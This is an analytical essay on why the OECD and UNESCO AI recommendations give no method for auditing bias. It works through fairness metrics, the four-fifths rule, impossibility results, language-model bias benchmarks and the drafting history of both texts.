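The table shows which components the texts supply. The numbers refer to the OECD's principles and recommendations and to UNESCO's paragraphs.

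| Component | OECD | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|
| System and use | No | Partly: sensitive uses that states should monitor, such as employment (62) |
| Groups | No | Partly: an open list of characteristics, which concerns access to AI (28) |
| Metric | No | No |
| Threshold | No | No: calls for testable levels, but only of safety and transparency (64) |
| Data and access | Partly: traceability (1.5(b)) | Partly: auditability and traceability (43), data broken down by group (76) |
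| Independence | No | Partly: external review (53), independent ethics officers (58) |
| Consequences | Partly: ways to override, repair or retire a harmful system (1.4(b)) | Partly: redress (55), re-certification (56), a ban on some public uses (57) |

UNESCO's Recommendation supplies parts of five components, and the OECD AI Principles supply parts of two. Neither text sets a metric or a threshold for bias, so an auditor could follow every provision in the table and still not know whether a gap of 40 percentage points is a failure.

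### The OECD's provisions on records, standards and indicators

The OECD's Recommendation does not use the word "audit". The closest provision is Principle 1.5(b), which says AI actors should ensure the traceability of datasets, processes and decisions, to make it possible to analyse a system's outputs and respond to inquiries. A company that did this well could show the statistician which version of the software scored each applicant and which data the developer used to train it. But the OECD does not specify who may inquire or what they may see, so the company could keep excellent records and still refuse to show them to the trade union.

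An auditor could still check a company against the OECD's provisions on process by establishing whether it keeps traceable records and whether its risk management covers harmful bias. Two competent auditors might well agree on the answers. ISO's guidelines concern this kind of audit, which examines how an organisation manages something. But the audit would assess only the company's procedures, so a company with good procedures could pass even if its software treated women badly.

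In Recommendation 2.5(c), the OECD calls on governments to promote "global technical standards for interoperable and trustworthy AI", developed by consensus among many stakeholders. Such a standard could supply the missing metric and threshold, and fairness would be a natural subject because it is among the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI. The OECD therefore does not reject measurement, but it does not ask for a standard on bias. Governments could do part of what 2.5(c) describes by promoting only a common format for exchanging data between AI systems.

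Under recommendation 2.5(d), governments should use "internationally comparable indicators" to measure AI research, development and deployment, and should gather evidence of progress in implementing the principles. An indicator might show what share of a country's companies use AI to screen applicants, but it would not show how the software treats women at any of them.

### UNESCO's calls for audits

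In paragraph 43 of its Recommendation, UNESCO calls for "oversight, impact assessment, audit and due diligence mechanisms". The list suggests that the member states saw these as different things, but they did not define any of them or specify who should develop the mechanisms. Under the same paragraph, the design of AI systems and institutions should ensure auditability, particularly to deal with conflicts with human rights. Auditability only means that an audit is possible, so a developer could build auditable software and never have it audited.

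Paragraph 53 asks governments to regulate ethical impact assessments, particularly those by public authorities. The assessments should establish oversight mechanisms that allow examination of algorithms, data and design processes, and that include "external review of AI systems". UNESCO makes outside review part of an impact assessment, whereas Raji and colleagues make a social impact assessment one of the documents in an audit. This difference matters because an auditor has to reach a finding, while an outside reviewer who joins an impact assessment may do no more than comment on it.

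UNESCO also does not specify how independent the reviewer has to be. A consultancy paid by the logistics company would be external, and so would a labour inspector with a legal right to enter. Ghanem and Al-Bander note the same gap in the British government's 2026 risk management toolkit for public-sector AI, which provides for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they should be.

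Paragraph 56 mentions certification, which "might include different levels of audit" of systems, data and adherence to ethical guidelines. This is the most detailed reference to auditing in UNESCO's text, but also one of its weakest requests, because UNESCO only encourages member states to consider certification. It adds that certification should not place an excessive administrative burden on small companies, among others. UNESCO does not specify how the levels would differ. One might involve reading the developer's documents and another testing the software on real applicants, which could produce very different findings. If the ethical guidelines are UNESCO's own, the auditor would also have to use "all reasonable efforts" from paragraph 29 as a criterion.

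Under paragraph 58, member states should encourage organisations to consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer, or some other mechanism, to oversee impact assessments, auditing and monitoring. This oversight would be useful if someone had already decided what the auditors should check. UNESCO does not explain how the officer would be independent. An officer who was employed by the logistics company and reported to the manager responsible for the software would have little independence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

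The consequences are clearer for public authorities than for companies. Under paragraph 57, authorities should assess their own existing and proposed AI systems and prohibit the use of any that would violate the state's human rights obligations. A public employment agency that found unlawful discrimination in its screening software would have to stop using it. But the agency would be assessing its own software, and it would still need a way to decide whether the software discriminated.

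Besides indicators and targets, paragraph 133 calls for evaluations of public and private institutions. These may include self-evaluations and tracer studies, which follow people over time. A tracer study of rejected applicants could show that many of the women went on to do heavy warehouse work elsewhere, which would be strong evidence against the software. But paragraph 133 relies on "agreed standards", which must come from another source.

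Paragraph 134 of UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest to a commitment to provide instructions for checking compliance. Member states "may wish to consider", among other things, an assessment guide that all AI actors could use to evaluate their own adherence to the policy recommendations. Even if a state produced such a guide, the logistics company would be assessing itself.

### Paragraph 64 and the absence of fairness

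In paragraph 64, UNESCO's Recommendation calls for standards with "measurable, testable levels", but only for safety and transparency. "Measurable" implies a metric, and "levels" implies something like a threshold. Neither text supplies a metric or a threshold for bias.

The wording alone doesn't show whether the drafters considered fairness and rejected it or never thought of it. Fairness may be missing because the paragraph begins with the safety and security of AI systems, though the paragraph also includes transparency, which is not part of that subject either.

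Adding the word "fairness" would not have put a test for bias into UNESCO's text, since paragraph 64 leaves the writing of standards to others. But UNESCO's member states would then have asked those who write the standards to define measurable levels of fairness. A transparency standard could still partly help. If it required employers to publish selection rates for men and women, the trade union would have the figures it needs, but no threshold to judge them against.

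## Why the word "fairness" does not determine a measurement

An auditor could choose among several fairness metrics, since the OECD and UNESCO texts do not specify one. Each metric matches a reasonable meaning of "fair", but they often give opposite results for the same software. Collecting more data does not remove the conflict, because the metrics measure different things.

### Five metrics for one hiring tool

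Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 500 are qualified for the job, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 200 are qualified. The base rate, the share of a group that has the property the tool predicts, is therefore 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The tool selects 500 people from group A, of whom 400 are qualified, and 200 from group B, of whom 160 are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
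|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): qualified and selected | 400 | 160 |
| False positives (FP): unqualified but selected | 100 | 40 |
| False negatives (FN): qualified but rejected | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives (TN): unqualified and rejected | 400 | 760 |

Five common metrics combine these counts in different ways.

| Metric | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 50% | 20% |
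| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 5% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all applicants | 80% | 92% |

An auditor turns a metric into a fairness test by checking whether its value is the same, or nearly the same, in both groups. The tool passes on true positive rates and precision, and fails on selection rates and false positive rates. Accuracy also differs, but it is higher for group B, whose members get far fewer of the jobs.

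People who favour equal selection rates think that groups should share evenly in valuable things such as jobs. They may also think that injustice caused the gap in qualifications. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this metric "statistical parity" and considers it well suited to hiring and university admissions, but hard to justify for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The metric ignores qualifications, so the company could equalise the selection rates by drawing 500 names from group B at random, even though about 400 of those people could not do the job.

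Equal true positive rates reflect the idea that people who can do the job deserve the same chance of getting it. The tool accepts four out of five qualified applicants in each group. It rejects 40 qualified people in group B, but their chances were no worse than those of qualified people in group A.

Equal false positive rates mean that people who lack a property are equally likely to be classified as having it, whichever group they belong to. In hiring, this error benefits the applicant, and the rates are unequal if an unqualified applicant has a one in five chance of a job in group A and one in twenty in group B. In a criminal court, the error harms a defendant whom the court treats as dangerous but who would not have reoffended. The formula is the same in both settings, but wrongly jailing someone is much more serious than giving someone an undeserved job.

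Equal precision means that a positive result is equally reliable for each group. A manager who receives the tool's list can expect four out of five people on it to be qualified, whichever group they come from. If precision were lower for group B, the manager would have reason to distrust the people selected from that group, including the qualified ones. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) makes the same argument about calibration, a related condition for tools that produce scores.

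Equal accuracy reflects the idea that everyone should get equally reliable decisions. It gives the same weight to rejecting a qualified person as to selecting an unqualified one, though applicants rarely do. Accuracy is high in group B because most of its members are unqualified and the tool rejects nearly all of those. If the tool rejected every applicant from group B, it would decide correctly on 800 of them. Its accuracy would then be 80%, the same as in group A, so the company could pass this test without hiring anyone from group B.

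### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for any of these metrics applies to selection rates and comes from the United States' 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as "evidence of adverse impact" (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024). The hiring tool's impact ratio, group B's selection rate divided by group A's, is 20/50, or 0.40, well below the threshold of 0.8.

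If the ratio is below 0.8, the employer can still justify the tool by showing that it predicts job performance, but under the guidelines the employer should also look for an equally good method with less adverse impact. A gap smaller than one-fifth may count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on only a few applicants, or if special recruiting made the pool of women or minority applicants unusual.

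The result also depends on counting selections rather than rejections. If a tool selected 98% of group A and 90% of group B, the impact ratio would be 0.92, and the tool would pass. Yet it would reject members of group B five times as often as members of group A (10% versus 2%).

The guidelines may soon be withdrawn. On 9 June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of the country's main employment discrimination statute. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule withdrawing its interpretation in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), that the Justice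 Department opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face claims over unequal results. The dispute is about whether unequal selection rates should count against an employer, not about how to calculate the impact ratio.

### The cost of a higher impact ratio

Suppose the company wants an impact ratio of 0.8 and leaves its decisions about group A unchanged. It must then select 40% of group B, or 400 people. Only 200 people in group B are qualified, so at least half of the 400 will be unqualified. Precision in group B falls to 50% or less, compared with 80% in group A.

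Even the 50% figure holds only if the tool finds every qualified person in group B. The true positive rate would then be 100% in group B and 80% in group A, so the company would pass the four-fifths rule but fail both tests that it passed before. If the tool still found only 160 of the 200, precision would be 40%, and the false positive rate in group B would rise from 5% to 30%.

The company could instead keep its 200 selections from group B and cut those from group A to 250. If four-fifths of the 250 were qualified, precision would be the same for both groups. But only 200 of the 500 qualified people in group A would get a job, a true positive rate of 40%, half that of group B. The company would also fill 450 posts instead of 700.

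### Why the metrics conflict

This problem became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal courts to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica calculated that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk, and concluded that the tool was biased. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that its precision was equal, meaning that defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Chouldechova showed that both calculations were right, and that equal precision made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable in this case.

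The counts from the hiring example are enough for the argument. For a group of *N* people, let *p* be the base rate, *TPR* and *FPR* the true and false positive rates, and *PPV* the precision (positive predictive value).

1. The group contains *pN* qualified people, and the tool selects *TPR* × *pN* of them.
2. For each qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* unqualified people. At a precision of 80%, that is one unqualified person for every four qualified ones.
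3. The group contains (1 − *p*)*N* unqualified people. Dividing the number of unqualified people selected by this total gives the false positive rate:

*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × *TPR*

For group A, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. Precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from *p*/(1 − *p*), the ratio of qualified to unqualified people. A developer can't adjust that ratio by changing the software.

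The result holds only when the base rates differ, the tool selects at least some qualified people, and some of those it selects are unqualified. Under these conditions, if precision is equal across the groups, their true positive rates, false positive rates or both must differ. If every person selected were qualified, the false positive rate would be zero in both groups, and all three metrics could be equal even if the tool missed some qualified applicants.

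In the COMPAS data, which covered 6,150 Black and white defendants in one Florida county, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a tool with the same precision and true positive rate for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Their first condition, calibration within groups, means that about 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 have the property, and likewise for other scores. The second is that people who have the property receive the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who lack the property also receive the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the tool predicts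 perfectly or the base rates are equal.

The hiring example shows why. Let *y* be the average score of qualified people and *x* the average score of unqualified people, with each average the same in both groups. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate, so 0.5*y* + 0.5*x* = 0.5 for group A and 0.2*y* + 0.8*x* = 0.2 for group B. The only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, so every qualified person must score 1 and everyone else 0.

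Kleinberg and colleagues also note that the theorem holds regardless of how the scores are produced. A recruiter who rated all 2,000 applicants by hand would face the same conflict, so a company can't avoid it by giving up the software.

The selection rate similarly equals *p* × *TPR*/*PPV*. When two groups have equal true positive rates and equal precision, the impact ratio is the ratio of their base rates, here 20/50, or 0.40. Even a tool that selected all the qualified applicants and nobody else would have this impact ratio.

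### How much the conflict matters

These proofs concern exact equality, which no auditor would demand. If 450 people in group B were qualified instead of 200, a tool with a true positive rate and precision of 80% in both groups would have false positive rates of 20% and about 16%, and an impact ratio of 0.9. With a reasonable tolerance, it would pass every test. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three of their fairness conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. But approximate fairness may be good enough for many systems, and an auditor can first work out from the base rates how large the conflict is.

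Better prediction also reduces the disagreement over errors, but the disagreement over selection rates remains however good the tool becomes. With the original base rates and a true positive rate and precision of 98%, the false positive rates would be 2% and 0.5%, a difference few people would care about, but the impact ratio would still be 0.40.

The company may be able to change the base rate. If it offered training before the screening that raised the number of qualified people in group B from 200 to 400, the same true positive rate and precision would produce 400 selections and an impact ratio of 0.8. This is often the most attractive solution, but it costs money, and a check of the software alone would not reveal that the company had this option.

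A more fundamental reply is that base rates may themselves reflect past discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, which is not the same as future crime. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate will be too high in the data. In hiring data, a group's base rate can instead be too low. Suppose "qualified" in the example means that earlier managers rated similar people highly, and that they failed to recognise half of the capable people in group B. Then 400 people in group B could do the job, and 200 of them are among the 800 recorded as unqualified. If the tool picks its 40 "false positives" from those 800 without regard to ability, about 10 of them are capable. It has then selected 170 of the 400 capable people, or 42.5%, although its true positive rate according to the records is 80%. The tool passes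 the test of equal true positive rates only because the test relies on the managers' judgements.

The records can also be accurate and still reflect an injustice. If group B has fewer qualified people because its members went to worse schools, better measurement will not change the base rate, and people disagree about whether an employer owes anyone a remedy for that. UNESCO's Recommendation can support either view. Under paragraph 29, AI actors should avoid "perpetuating" biased outcomes, which suggests comparing selection rates, since a tool that turns unequal schooling into unequal hiring arguably perpetuates the inequality. But the international law that paragraph 28 refers to allows distinctions based on what a job requires, which suggests comparing selection rates only among qualified people.

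Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A statistician can calculate what the company and the applicants would lose under each metric, but someone else has to decide which metric matters most. Some metrics may be unsuitable in a particular setting, as Chouldechova thinks statistical parity is in criminal justice. In hiring, though, both equal selection rates and equal true positive rates have serious defenders.

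### Choosing and combining groups

Even with an agreed metric, the result depends on which groups are compared. The American guidelines require employers to keep records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups. They do not apply under the laws on age and disability discrimination, so an employer could comply with the four-fifths rule while its software rejected almost everyone over 50.

Broad categories can also hide gaps like the one between younger and older women at the logistics company. For example, the guidelines put Asians and Pacific Islanders into one group, so the required records would not show whether one fares much worse than the other.

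Combinations of attributes raise a similar difficulty. Suppose groups A and B each have 500 men and 500 women, and a different tool selects 250 men and 150 women from group A, and 150 men and 250 women from group B. The selection rate is 40% for each group and for each sex, so both impact ratios are 1, a perfect result. But the rate is 50% for men from group A and 30% for men from group B, a ratio of 0.6. An auditor has to compare the four combinations of group and sex to find this disparity.

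The obvious remedy of comparing every combination soon leaves too few people in each group. Sex, five ethnic categories and three age bands make 30 combinations, so 2,000 applicants leave an average of 67 in each. If an auditor ran 30 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%. The impact ratio adds another problem because it compares every group with the one that has the highest rate. Among 30 small groups, the highest rate is probably partly due to luck, which makes all the others look worse.

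Small employers have this problem even with two groups. If a tool selects 5 of 10 applicants from group A and 2 of 10 from group B, the impact ratio is again 0.40. But a random draw of seven from the 20 applicants would give group B two places or fewer about 17% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, chance could not plausibly explain selection rates of 50% and 20%. When numbers are small, the guidelines allow agencies to look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. Neither the OECD nor UNESCO offers advice on this.

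### Missing data about applicants

Many employers don't ask applicants which groups they belong to, applicants may decline to answer, and some countries restrict the collection of data on ethnic origin. An auditor might then guess from names or addresses, which tends to make the gap look smaller. Suppose the auditor misclassifies a fifth of each group in the hiring example, and the errors are unrelated to who gets selected. The people classed as group A then consist of 800 true members, selected at a rate of 50%, and 200 members of group B, selected at 20%, so their overall rate is 44%. The rate for those classed as group B is 26%. The measured impact ratio is therefore 0.59, although the true ratio is 0.40.

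An employer that suspects a gap has a reason not to collect the data. The American guidelines are meant to prevent this. If an employer has not kept the required records, and a group holds fewer of the jobs than its share of the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer that the selection process has an adverse impact. Neither recommendation has a comparable provision. The United States may also collect less of this data in future, since the EEOC (2026) has proposed ending employers' reports on the make-up of their workforce. Those reports cover employees and not applicants, so even with them, an auditor needs the company's own records to calculate selection rates.

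The lack of data about rejected applicants also limits the choice of metric. In the hiring example, the company rejected 1,300 applicants, 140 of whom could have done the job. It can calculate selection rates and, after a few months, precision. To calculate the true positive rate, the false positive rate or accuracy, it would also need to know which of the rejected applicants could have done the job. This gives companies a practical reason to prefer some metrics over others, regardless of which is morally most important.

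### Language models

An auditor calculates the five metrics by counting decisions. If an employer uses a language model, a system that generates text, to accept or reject applicants, an auditor can still count who passes. The model's developer cannot assess every use this way, because other customers use the same model to write references, summarise interviews or answer questions about maternity leave. A reference letter has no selection rate, and there is no agreed way to tell which of two letters is "correct".

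Researchers therefore use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of inputs with a method for scoring the responses. The University of Edinburgh's *Gendered by Design* describes a common type with pairs of inputs that differ only in gender. Such a test, like one with two matching job applications, is based on another moral idea, that a person's sex should make no difference to the result. It also differs from the five metrics, because a hiring tool that never received any information about group membership would pass a paired test perfectly and could still have an impact ratio of 0.40.

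#### UNESCO's 2024 study

In March 2024, UNESCO published a study of bias in three language models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. Part of the study covered the words that the models associate with women and men. According to UNDP's *AI, gender bias and development*, the models often placed women in domestic or subservient roles and linked them with words such as "home", "family" and "children". NDTV's *AI Tools By OpenAI, Meta Show Sexist Stereotypes, Says UNESCO* reports that the study found "unequivocal evidence of prejudice against women" in each model, with less bias in GPT-3.5 than in the other two.

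The researchers also had the models complete sentences about different groups. *Generative AI shows clear gender and racial bias, UNESCO finds* (nadja.co, 2024) reports that 70% of Llama 2's completions and 60% of GPT-2's were negative for sentences that began "a gay person is". ChatGPT, which OpenAI had adjusted using people's ratings of its answers, produced positive or neutral text in more than 80% of cases for all subjects.

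These large numbers show that the choice of model and the way a developer trains it matter a great deal, but they are harder to use in an audit. A 70% share of negative completions is a bias in the group sense only if the share is lower for some comparison group, such as straight people. Somebody also has to decide what counts as negative. One of Llama 2's completions was "The gay person was regarded as the lowest in the social hierarchy", which could express contempt or begin a story about prejudice. The models are also old, so the figures are useful mainly as history.

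#### Prompts and wording

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks covering bias and many other subjects. About half of the benchmark papers discussed whether the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and nearly all had weaknesses in at least one area. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether one model is less biased than another or scored better by chance.

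*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measured how much models' answers depend on how a question is asked. The study used 200 statements expressing stereotypes, including some about combinations such as gender and ethnicity. It asked eight models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with each statement, using five wordings with the same meaning. In 17.1% of the 1,600 model-statement pairs, the answer changed with the wording.

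Some of that change would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to an identical question. In a matched comparison, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings and in 6.3% across three identical requests. The wording had little effect on the overall ranking of the models, and the type of task mattered more. Gan and colleagues put the same statements into four formats, three of them imitating older bias benchmarks. The format changed which model ranked as less biased in 9 of the 28 possible pairs, so a company choosing the less biased of two models could get a different answer depending on the format.

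An auditor can reduce this problem without collecting more responses. Gan and colleagues simulated audits with 200 responses per model and compared the results with the average over 360 prompts. An audit that used a single prompt template was off by 10.63 percentage points, while one that sampled at random from all the prompts was off by 1.86. But the average depends on which prompts the researchers wrote, and they acknowledge that they did not take these from real use and set no pass mark.

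Gan and colleagues required models to choose an answer and explain it. In 34.2% of the responses, either the choice or the explanation, but not both, counted as biased. An auditor who reads only the choices would therefore reach a different result from one who reads the explanations, and Gan and colleagues do not treat either as the correct measure.

#### What bias benchmarks measure

Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in a similar order. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety in a broad sense that includes bias. Rankings on benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Sometimes a shared format, such as multiple choice, accounted for more of the agreement between two benchmarks than the concept they were both meant to measure.

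Two benchmarks can agree only weakly without either being faulty. One may test whether a model repeats insults and the other whether it assumes that nurses are women, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other. Desai and colleagues accept that such differences may reflect distinct but valid ideas of the concept. An auditor faces the same difficulty here as with the hiring metrics.

Desai and colleagues have a more specific criticism of BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions can't be answered from the text, and the model should say so instead of relying on a stereotype. A typical item might describe a man and a woman who applied for a warehouse job and ask which of them was too weak for it. A model with good reading comprehension will answer correctly, whatever associations it has learned about women. This may explain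 why Desai and colleagues found that rankings by accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks. A high score may therefore mostly show that a model reasons well.

When companies release a commercial model, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result they report. An auditor who read the OECD's "state of the art" as normal company practice would therefore accept a good BBQ score, but one who read it as the best method known to researchers would ask for something else.

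## Why governments agreed on principles without a method

Before governments negotiated either text, researchers had shown that fairness metrics conflict. The policy chapter of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019) cites Chouldechova's proof and a lecture called "21 fairness definitions and their politics", so at least some OECD staff knew about the problem. But neither the OECD's short drafting history nor UNESCO's report on its negotiations explains why governments left out a way to measure bias. Some likely reasons appear in what governments wrote about other provisions, and the rest are inferences.

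### Drafting at the OECD

National delegations and the OECD's advisory committees nominated most members of the 2018 expert group. The OECD's list of participants includes people from Russia and Singapore, which are not OECD members. The group first met in Paris in September 2018. Its fourth and last meeting took place in Dubai from 7 to 9 February 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum's *OECD AI Expert Group Meeting*. The governments' digital policy committee wrote its draft in March, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and approved it on 14 and 15 March.

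At least one participant wanted audits. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents unions at the OECD, had two people in the group. TUAC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a report on the first meeting, lists the unions' priorities, including to "audit machine learning techniques against bias and security risks". The Council adopted no such measure. TUAC's *OECD Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence calls for a "fair transition"* still welcomed the principles in May 2019, but said that policies now had to be "concretely developed". The OECD's drafting history doesn't mention audits, so it is unclear whether anyone argued against the unions' proposal.

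TUAC (2019) reported that the ministers who adopted the Recommendation failed to agree on the substance of a joint declaration, and a chair's summary instead described the views of a "prevailing majority". The AI principles passed at the same meeting, probably in part because they contained little that any government minded.

### Drafting at UNESCO

UNESCO's negotiations are better documented. In March 2020 its Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all its regions, who wrote a first version in about six weeks. A public consultation produced more than 50,000 comments, and the experts finished a revised draft in September. Forty-eight member states then commented in writing.

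According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), representatives of 102 member states took part in the online negotiations. The United States attended as an observer. The first session, from 26 to 30 April 2021, covered only a small part of the text. Delegates worked through most of the rest in informal consultations before the final session, from 21 to 25 June. They discussed more than 300 amendments in just over 40 hours of consultations, or about eight minutes each.

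The table compares the experts' two drafts with the wording that delegates approved in June 2021 and the General Conference adopted that November (UNESCO, 2021). The drafts are UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) and *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

| Subject | May 2020 | September 2020 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
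| Effort against bias | "all efforts" | "all efforts" | "all reasonable efforts" |
| What AI actors should minimise | "socio-technical biases", such as racial and gender biases | "inappropriate" biases "based on identity prejudice" | "discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes" |
| Remedy in the fairness principle | None | "a possibility to have a remedy" | "Effective remedy should be available" |
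| Characteristics in the fairness principle | Race, ethnicity, gender, age, culture | A longer list, with sexual orientation and gender identity | Adds race, colour and descent, drops sexual orientation and gender identity |
| Certification | Similar to that for medical devices | "validated by authorized parties in each country" | Neither phrase |
| Accountability | Auditability | Auditability | Auditability and "audit" mechanisms |

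The delegates weakened some duties. They added the word "reasonable", and governments that had been "obliged to demonstrate equity" between groups now "should promote" it. The rapporteur does not record who asked for these changes or why.

Other changes made the text stronger. If the warehouse software underestimated women's strength because of poor data, the company could have argued under the September draft that no "identity prejudice" was involved. The adopted wording covers biased outcomes whatever their cause. The September draft's paragraph on datasets also lacks the request to break data down by gender and "other bases".

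The most important cut for auditing was probably to certification. The experts had drawn a comparison with medical devices, which regulators sort into classes by risk, and the riskier ones usually need an outside assessment before sale. The experts dropped this comparison after the public consultation, and governments removed the "authorized parties" later, during their own revision. If those parties had stayed, somebody in each country would have had to decide what a certified system must achieve, and might have chosen a test for bias.

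The experts had never written a metric or a threshold, so the governments had none to delete. The rapporteur's report mentions no proposal for one either. Lack of expertise is at most part of the explanation, since member states had sent "technical and legal experts" to negotiate.

### The need for consensus

The governments could have prescribed a universal test, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every AI system that selects people. They could also have prescribed a procedure requiring anyone who uses such a system to name the groups, metric and threshold, explain those choices, and publish the result. A good reason to reject the universal test may not apply to the procedure.

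Political scientists compare international agreements by how binding and precise they are, and by how much power they give a third party, such as a court, to interpret them. States often choose agreements that are softer on all three measures because these are easier to reach and take away less of their sovereignty. Softer agreements also help when nobody knows how a rule will work out, or when governments want different things.

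UNESCO's negotiations fit this theory, most clearly in the dispute over which characteristics to list. Delegates could not agree on a list in April, and the plenary did not approve the proposal from the working group they set up. They accepted the list only after later consultations, with the words "any other grounds" at the end. A government that wanted another characteristic could read it into those words, and other governments could ignore it. Delegates also added "on a voluntary basis" at Russia's request, although several thought the text was already clearly non-binding.

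Yet a voluntary text can be precise. The Codex Alimentarius, a collection of food standards that governments negotiate but need not adopt, limits lead in infant formula to 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. Every government wants less lead in baby food, and toxicologists can estimate the harm lead does. Governments have no comparable agreement about whether a fair employer should equalise selection rates or true positive rates across groups.

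A precise number can also embarrass a government, even when it is not binding. If UNESCO's members had agreed on a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 and a public employment agency used the warehouse software, which has a ratio of 0.33, journalists could report that the government had missed its own target. It is much harder to prove that a government has failed to "promote social justice".

The need for consensus therefore explains fairly well why the texts contain no universal test. It is a weaker reason for omitting a disclosure procedure, because governments can agree that employers should publish a metric without agreeing on which one is right. But disclosure met some resistance. The September draft gave people a "right to be aware" of decisions based on algorithms, and delegates removed the word "right". Singapore warned that a general requirement to share code or datasets might infringe privacy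 and intellectual property and weaken cybersecurity. Publishing two selection rates would reveal far less than publishing code.

### Differences in discrimination law

A universal test would also have had to fit very different laws. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1971 that an employment test can be unlawful because of its unequal results, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. Congress wrote this disparate impact rule into statute in 1991, and the four-fifths rule gave federal agencies an initial numerical threshold.

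EU law on indirect discrimination has no such number, so courts decide case by case whether a gap is large enough. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a two-year service requirement for protection against unfair dismissal. The European Court of Justice thought this gap did not appear large enough on its own, but said a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. The impact ratio was 0.89, so the requirement would also have passed the four-fifths rule, but an auditor working under the European approach can't decide the question from that ratio alone.

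In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, and the EEOC then decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September. The order did not repeal the statute. It also cannot explain why the two texts lack an audit method, because governments had adopted them years earlier. But it shows the risk of copying one country's test, since an international recommendation containing the four-fifths rule would now include a standard that the US government no longer supports.

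Countries also disagree about collecting the data. American employers must keep records by race. In France, however, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that diversity studies may use objective data but may not be based on ethnic origin or race. EU data protection law generally forbids processing data on ethnic origin, and the EU's AI Act later added another exception, for detecting and correcting bias. A logistics company could therefore calculate an impact ratio by race in Ohio but would have great difficulty doing so in Lyon.

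The OECD knew of this difficulty. In its 2019 book, it warned that an AI system can rely on a proxy, which is permitted information that closely tracks a forbidden characteristic, as an address may track ethnic origin. It added that "the only way to detect these proxies" is to collect the sensitive data too. UNESCO's member states listed race, gender and disability among their examples of sensitive data that need "full security", and two paragraphs later encouraged breaking datasets down by group.

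Differences over disparate impact and ethnic statistics may have kept a test out of UNESCO's text, but this is an inference, because the rapporteur's report mentions neither subject. Some delegates did oppose legal uniformity in general. They objected to a phrase about "harmonizing" AI law, arguing that a variety of norms might allow for improvement, and UNESCO's members removed it.

The legal differences are a strong argument against a universal test for ethnic origin. They matter less for sex, which employers can usually record. In 2019 France began requiring large companies to publish a gender equality score out of 100 and to take corrective measures if they scored below 75. French criminal law also allows paired applications as evidence of discrimination, and these require no records of real applicants' ethnic origin. The procedure could work in both countries if a company in Lyon stated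 which comparisons the law prevented it from making.

### Changing technology

The OECD says in its introduction to the Recommendation that it wanted a standard that was "implementable and flexible enough to stand the test of time". This is the clearest reason on record for the general wording, although it concerns the whole text and not bias in particular. UNESCO's delegates tried to avoid long lists, partly because new developments could make the lists out of date.

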